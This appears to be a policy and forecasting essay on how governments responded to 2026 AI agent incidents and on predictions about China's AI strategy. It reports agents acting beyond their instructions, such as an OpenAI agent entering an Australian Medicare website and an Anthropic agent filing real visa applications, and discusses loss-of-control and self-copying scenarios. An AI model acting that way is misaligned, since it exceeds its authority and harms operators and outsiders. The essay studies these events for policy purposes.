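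Six days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern", and the government began to consider new laws. Both reactions were understandable. The cybersecurity team had found and fixed a flaw in an old website that exposed little of value. The prime minister was responding to an American company's software entering a government computer without anyone telling it to. When a ministerial aide asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the head of cybersecurity replied that it hadn't, because the team had so far treated the matter "from a cyber incident perspective". People's roles influenced how they saw the incident, much as departments influenced the business executives in Robert Jervis's example.

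Neither side was eager for publicity. On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that incidents affecting outsiders go on what the company calls a "Slow Track". On September 18, staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they did. The cybersecurity head planned to ask the company not to announce anything without mutual agreement.

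At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

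A reporting law would have helped, but less than people arguing about the 84-day delay have suggested. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within three days of finding the incident, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, but the incident would still have gone unnoticed for 54 days. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). There, too, most of the delay came before the company knew. To shorten that part of the delay, a rule would have to make developers monitor their agents more closely, which costs more than reporting incidents.

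### What Washington did

The first collective American response was the White House Accord of September 29, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors that Trump called "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group. Its other leaders are the heads of the FTC and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

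The Force has 120 days to give Trump its recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) mentions this deadline alongside the October 4 announcement. If the count starts then, the report would be due on February 1, 2027. But Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, so the report would be due on February 12. Forecasting questions about the report should allow for both dates.

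| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| October 9 | The Force says that developers must disclose incidents at once | No new rule behind it |
| October 15 | Michael gets the job of designing a reporting system | None yet |
| October 16 | Three federal agencies publish practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |
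| November 5 | The Justice Department announces its own AI task force | Coordinates enforcement of existing law |
| November 12 | The Force discusses national reporting standards | None yet |

The demand for immediate disclosure came after an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form didn't load, it looked for the real one. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic reported them itself. The Force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Clayton later said the group was considering mandatory reporting, a possibility its charter also raises (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

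The voluntary practices of October 16 define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if no outsider is affected, and the agencies also want to hear of near misses. The definition gives forecasters an event they can count, which earlier talk of "warning shots" did not. But the count would depend on the companies' candor, so a rise could mean that agents were behaving worse or that companies were reporting more honestly.

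Companies may be reluctant to report candidly because, as Hoefer points out, a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department will deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Force. Anthropic's staff might also reasonably wonder how Michael, who is designing the reporting system, would use an account of their worst mistakes, since he signed the March memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

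American law also protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but in November the 2015 act that provides this protection was due to expire within weeks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the time, the Force was discussing how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

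Michael gave one reason for moving quickly on November 4, when he promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI labs. He said that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He was at least partly trying to make legislation unnecessary. The Democrats who won the midterm elections may not go along. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, said that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate AI companies.

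### Binding rules in Australia and Europe

On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review he had commissioned in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can impose "significant penalties". The government is also considering a new offense of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

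These were plans, not laws, and some headlines overstated them. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). But Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would require proper notification. Legislation is expected in 2027. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news report reposted in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

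Australia was interested in regulating AI before the Medicare incident. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight earlier in 2026, and the government was working on AI standards. In an August poll, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. The incident probably made the plans stricter and brought them forward, but a forecaster shouldn't attribute the whole policy to it.

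The European Union had binding rules before these incidents. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act grew out of years of ordinary lawmaking, which any European official could have followed. Despite the reporting requirement, OpenAI left at least one incident unreported, according to LawAI. It's unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

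### Whether warning shots bring binding rules

Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop thought that a moderate AI catastrophe would triple the chance of US limits on computing power. By early December 2026, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the US government had responded to the incidents with promises, task forces and investigations, but no binding rule. This is only modest evidence against the idea that an alarming incident is enough to produce binding rules. Nobody died and the agents took little of value, so supporters of that idea can argue that the incidents weren't serious enough.

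They can also say it's early. Congress took about eight months to pass new accounting rules after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and about 17 months to pass a law on oil pollution after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Congress acted in both cases, so they show how long a law can take but not how often a scandal produces one. If Congress has passed nothing on AI incidents by the end of 2027, this excuse will be much weaker.

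Jervis thought people could more easily explain away evidence that arrives in small pieces. In 2026, companies disclosed incidents one at a time, often weeks or months late, and the American response was weak, as his hypothesis would predict. But officials didn't exactly explain the incidents away. Clayton took them seriously, said that developers were responsible, and still preferred dialogue. An administration that opposes regulation can accept that there is a problem and choose a voluntary remedy, so its beliefs about regulation may explain its response better than its beliefs about AI do.

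Governments reacted more sharply when an agent entered their own systems. The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than the Medicare break-in, but it was the Medicare break-in that led a prime minister to promise a regulator. Twenty useless visa applications prompted the Force's demand for immediate disclosure. With so few cases this may be a coincidence, and Australia differs from the United States in other ways, such as having no frontier developer of its own to protect. Still, whose computers an agent entered might predict a government's response better than how clever the agent was.

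A technical expert would have had an advantage in predicting the incidents. AISI's simulation suggested that agents might attack targets nobody had given them, and OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare break-in at least four weeks before Australia did. But expertise in AI was little help in predicting that Australia would promise a regulator while the United States formed a task force. It was more useful to know that Australia was already writing AI standards and that the United States had spent the year rejecting mandatory ones.

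### Preparing without a forecast

If experts can't reliably predict the next incident or the reaction to it, governments could prepare in a way that depends less on prediction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, and was then badly prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Its national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it would exclude many of the AI dangers people worry about.

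Mengesha and colleagues propose that planners start from a varied set of crises instead. They consider four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. Crises of each kind vary by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose, which gives eight combinations per kind. For each crisis, raters judge whether each government capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much damage it might do.

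In a pilot, the ability to mobilize institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for choosing priorities. But mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of the scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32 percent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, covered only 13 of 65, and rated each at most twice. The results are tentative, as the researchers acknowledge.

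Their method still requires some forecasting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency shutdown team would help in 5 scenarios out of 20 and a better hotline in the other 15. Planners who treat all scenarios alike would choose the hotline. But if each of the 5 has a 4 percent chance of happening in a given year and each of the 15 has a 1 percent chance, the team would be useful 0.20 times a year on average and the hotline 0.15 times. A government that can afford just one has to guess at the probabilities. The method is most useful for finding cheap capabilities that help in many crises.

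Mengesha and colleagues also suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers, then asking who would detect the copying, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The Medicare break-in was much milder, but it showed how the same questions were answered in a real case.

| Question | What happened in Australia |
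|---|---|
| Who detects it? | OpenAI, after about eight weeks; no Australian agency did |
| Which agency is in charge? | A website's own cybersecurity team, until the matter reached the prime minister's office |
| Whom does it consult? | The cyber intelligence agency after five days, the AI Safety Institute after nine |
| What legal powers does it need? | The government was still deciding in November |

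Some of these gaps would be easy to close. With a hotline like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed, OpenAI's emailed warning would not have had to wait a day and a half in an inbox. OpenAI already knew about the break-in when Marles met Altman about a week before the email arrived, but the government received no formal notice until the email reached Services Australia.

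## Forecasts of how Beijing would respond

Forecasts about Beijing are harder to check than forecasts about Washington, yet much of the argument for drastic American action depends on them. An American court published the emails between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Australia's parliament has the text messages about the Medicare break-in, but no comparable record exists for China. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, releases short summaries of some of its meetings and doesn't disclose who disagreed. The most influential forecasts are that China will centralize its AI research and steal American models, that rival states will sabotage any project close to superintelligence, and that American export controls will hold China back.

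### Centralization and theft

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to notice AGI once AI started to automate software engineering and AI companies' revenue grew very quickly. They would then realize what falling behind would mean for national power, and mobilize. He expected China to build bigger training clusters than the United States, because he thought electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He also expected Chinese spies to steal the American labs' algorithms. He thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to those labs as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that theft would erase this lead.

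In *AI 2027*, China's leader, who prefers factories to software companies, gives in to party hawks in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize AI research. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and prepare to move to a secure site at a nuclear power plant. China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The collective gets almost half of that, or about 6 percent of the world total, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent by August 2027. China also lags in algorithms, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. They expect to get only one chance and debate whether to wait for a better model, but steal the current one in February 2027.

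*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) attacks both forecasts. Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI in 2027 at "approximately zero" because he thinks computers cannot make the judgments that politics and war require. He also points out that defense contractors and purchasing offices profit from the fear that China will win. Such motives are a reason to check the forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. His argument about AGI doesn't show this either, because Beijing could mobilize over a model that falls short of AGI but is excellent at hacking.

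Aschenbrenner had already acknowledged that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI because it threatens the party, but wrote that he "wouldn't count on it". That is a reason to prepare for a Chinese effort, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Kokotajlo's team mostly faced the opposite complaint, that it had underestimated China. It replied that American companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

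By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a merger, and DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Xiaomi were still releasing competing models. In *AI 2027*, though, the first step is only companies arranging to share information, which outsiders might miss. The forecast's timing is also less precise than it looks, since co-author Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten has China starting to take AI seriously in early 2027, at about the same time as the United States.

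The forecast of theft is even harder to score. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He didn't list the breakthroughs, and a lab may not know that anything was stolen. Leaks are plausible. RAND notes that valuable algorithmic insights are often compact and easy to pass on, so they can leak in many ways. War on the Rocks judged in 2025 that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting the labs.

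In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing designs for AI chips and data centers while he worked with Chinese companies. But nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Chinese companies also have an easier method, called distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Good Chinese models are therefore weak evidence of espionage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China had a 90 percent chance of getting this close to the lead if its spies had taken key methods, and a 70 percent chance if they hadn't. Someone who first put the chance of theft at 50 percent should raise it only to 56 percent.

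### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted a different response from a threatened state. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the AI, which puts everyone at risk, or keeps control, which lets it dominate everyone else. Its rivals will therefore disable the project before it finishes, and because every state expects this, none dares to try. The three call this deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

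Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to begin with espionage. It might then sabotage training covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the data or making chips fail more often. After that, they expect open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To contain such a conflict, they want states to make these steps clear to each other, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections. An AI inspector might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the project stays within the agreed limits.

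In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner recommends an American Manhattan Project for AI because he thinks it would protect the American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against one in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they think satellites would easily spot it and China would attack it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the serious objection that AI may make surveillance and cyber defense so good that covert sabotage stops working. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats to fire missiles at data centers, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had partly answered this in their original paper, arguing that no state could fully protect a project because burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders could still damage it. They also suggested agreements not to fortify data centers, like the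 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defenses. Their answer works better for missiles than for hacking, since a state with greatly improved cyber defense could block cyberattacks without burying its data centers.

History gives the prediction only mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States didn't attack China's program or the Soviet one, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but these countries were all much weaker than the United States or China is today. Superpowers might still attempt quiet sabotage of a training run, because it would be less provocative than bombing a reactor.

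MAIM also requires the government that would sabotage a rival's project to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this government puts the harm from a dominant rival at 100 and its own loss from sabotage, including retaliation, at 10. If it thinks the rival's project has a 30 percent chance of achieving dominance, the expected harm is 30, and it has good reason to attack. If it thinks the chance is 2 percent, the expected harm is only 2, and it should leave the project alone.

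No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier training run. This could mean that deterrence works, that no state has yet made an obvious bid for dominance, or that governments don't take superintelligence seriously enough to act. Sabotage may also have happened in secret, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. The forecast can be properly tested only if a state openly starts a project to dominate the others.

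### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best AI chips. Supporters of the restrictions expect Chinese developers to have fewer and worse chips, run fewer experiments, train smaller models and fall behind. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China continues to compete using smuggled, old and domestic chips, but the domestic chips are about three years behind, and the fictional Chinese developer DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain.

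Aschenbrenner disagreed. He argued that China could already make chips good enough for a frontier project, comparable to the older Nvidia A100. A Huawei chip gave only two to three times less performance for the money, he argued, so China could make up the difference by spending more. He wasn't sure that China could make enough of these chips. He and Kokotajlo both had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but this evidently didn't lead them to agree on how Chinese industry would cope.

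DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He presumably wants the ban lifted, which is a reason to overstate the chip shortage, but a founder who wants to impress customers and recruits also has a reason to play it down. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin treats the shortage of computing power as something China is now managing. Huawei has designed a system that links up to 8,192 of its AI chips into one large computer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says better software for Huawei's chips could narrow the gap with Western ones.

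The controls seem to have made AI development in China harder and more expensive without stopping it. The best open models, many of them made by Chinese companies, were three to six months behind the leaders in June 2026, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been if Chinese companies had had unlimited Nvidia chips. The controls also gave these companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which could strengthen the industry the controls were meant to hold back.

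American policy has wavered too. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. Anyone forecasting the effect of export controls has to predict the arguments within Washington as well as Beijing's reaction.

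### What Beijing publishes, funds and buys

Chinese leaders have published a good deal about what they want from AI.

| Date | Official text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan for AI | China becomes the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | Officials should value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and guard against risks |
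| April 2025 | Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session | China should be self-reliant in AI and emphasize applications |
| August 2025 | State Council "AI Plus" plan | AI agents and smart devices reach over 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |

The Chinese phrase in the 2023 text is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo met five months after ChatGPT appeared, so the leaders may have meant chatbots. An American reader could still take the sentence as a commitment to build AGI.

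The documents show only what Chinese leaders chose to make public. They suggest that leaders see AI mainly as a way to modernize the economy and depend less on foreign technology. This fits how Chinese regulators acted in 2025, when they urged companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington let Nvidia resume selling it to China. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably want every chip it could get, though it might still discourage purchases if it feared hidden access in American hardware or wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

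Public information on funding also shows nothing like the $200 billion crash program that RAND invented for its Two Moonshots exercise. State-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025, and Beijing has put much more into chipmaking. Local governments spend money too, so nobody has a reliable total.

Procurement records are more concrete but cover only what agencies publish. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. The military was mostly buying tools for particular jobs, such as analyzing intelligence, scheduling maintenance and guiding vehicles. These contracts predate ChatGPT, and published records would not include a secret AGI project.

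Some specialists think China is more ambitious about AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in which AI agents learn by interacting with natural environments. Beijing scientists proposed this approach in 2021 as an alternative way to reach AGI, and the project's backers plan to extend it nationwide. The project involves the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a state institute that CSET calls an AGI developer. So parts of the Chinese state take AGI seriously, but they may not expect to reach it by training ever larger language models, and an analyst who looks only for giant data centers could miss their effort. Xi may not share the scientists' hopes, however.

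The Chinese government still lets companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the weights were like the plans for an atomic bomb. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical case in which Zhipu releases GLM 6, a model anyone can download, and security experts discover that it is as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding unknown software flaws. If Beijing blocked such a release in real life, that would be strong evidence that its leaders had begun to see model weights as dangerous or strategic.

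Beijing's lack of a crash AI program is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe about AI. Ben Buchanan says Biden's officials expected transformative AI soon, and they didn't start a crash program either.

### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced agreements on trade and on better communication about AI risks. After the September meeting, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China alongside the channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

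Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the American title is weak evidence of what his government expects the technology to become. It also doesn't show that the Americans wanted to talk about superintelligence and the Chinese about ordinary AI.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither the Chinese summary nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

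BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account includes no such agreement, although Beijing would have had good reason to publicize one, so the claim needs confirmation. The two sides did agree to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" in their relations. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that officials now had to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

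Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government worried enough to sign one would also see that a lead of a few months could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary halt would fail without inspections and a threat of force. Neither government agreed to limit what it builds in the 2026 talks, so the talks don't refute either view. They do show that the two governments could discuss AI's dangers while fighting over chips.

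| Prediction about China | Evidence by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 | Weakened |
| American labs leak key AGI methods by June 2026 | Cannot be scored from public evidence |
| Spies steal the leading lab's model in February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The best Chinese models stay about six months behind | Roughly supported |
| Rivals sabotage any bid for dominance | Untested |
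| Export controls leave Chinese developers short of good chips | Supported |
| Washington and Beijing don't agree on a safety treaty | Supported so far |

### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence analysts use the term *mirror-imaging* for the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world as they do. India's new governing party promised in its 1998 manifesto to acquire nuclear weapons, but American intelligence failed to predict India's tests that May. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah partly blamed the assumption that Indian politicians would behave like American ones. General Groves made a similar mistake when he judged the Soviet bomb program by how hard the work had been for American companies.

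People in AI labs are especially prone to this error. Someone who has spent years working on AGI, among colleagues who think it will decide the future, may find it hard to imagine a well-informed leader who cares more about electric cars. Both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe a Chinese government that "wakes up", as if there were one correct view of AI and Beijing only had to notice it. Chinese leaders might learn everything the labs know and still prioritize factories, jobs or the party's control of information. They might also fear AI more than losing a race.

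The opposite mistake is to assume that Chinese leaders can't believe in AGI because their published plans are about adoption rates. Forecasters can best guard against this by deciding beforehand what they would expect to see if Xi believed AGI was close. He might stop companies from publishing their best weights, move computing power from many firms to one, buy every foreign chip available and restrict researchers' travel. In early 2025 there were reports that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. That could be a sign that Xi believes AGI is close, but a government worried about poaching or the arrest of its citizens might do the same.

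### How a forecast can help cause a race

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wanted, because each treats the other's precautions as a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government would start a crash AGI program if it thought the other had more than a 40 percent chance of running one. Both put the chance at 30 percent, so neither starts one. An influential essay then raises Washington's estimate to 45 percent. Washington starts a program, and Beijing sees it and starts its own. The essay's prediction about China comes true, but only because the essay led Washington to act.

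Some evidence supports the first step. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant *AI 2027* partly as a warning about racing. But when an interviewer asked Vice President Vance, who had read it, whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know and wondered whether China would stop too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* treats this answer as proof that the warning failed. One answer can't prove that, and Vance may have worried about China before he read the scenario.

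The title of Richard Hanania's essay *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* raises the possibility that Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing will provoke a Chinese response. Chinese officials can read his claim that the United States "must win" and the US-China commission's recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI, and they don't need to believe in AGI to find them threatening. An official who thought superintelligence was a fantasy might still want a Chinese program in case the Americans were right.

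So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has started a crash AI program that outsiders can see. If Beijing starts one in 2027, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* will appear to have predicted it correctly, but China's leaders could have been reacting to better AI, to American chip controls or to years of reading that America intended to win.
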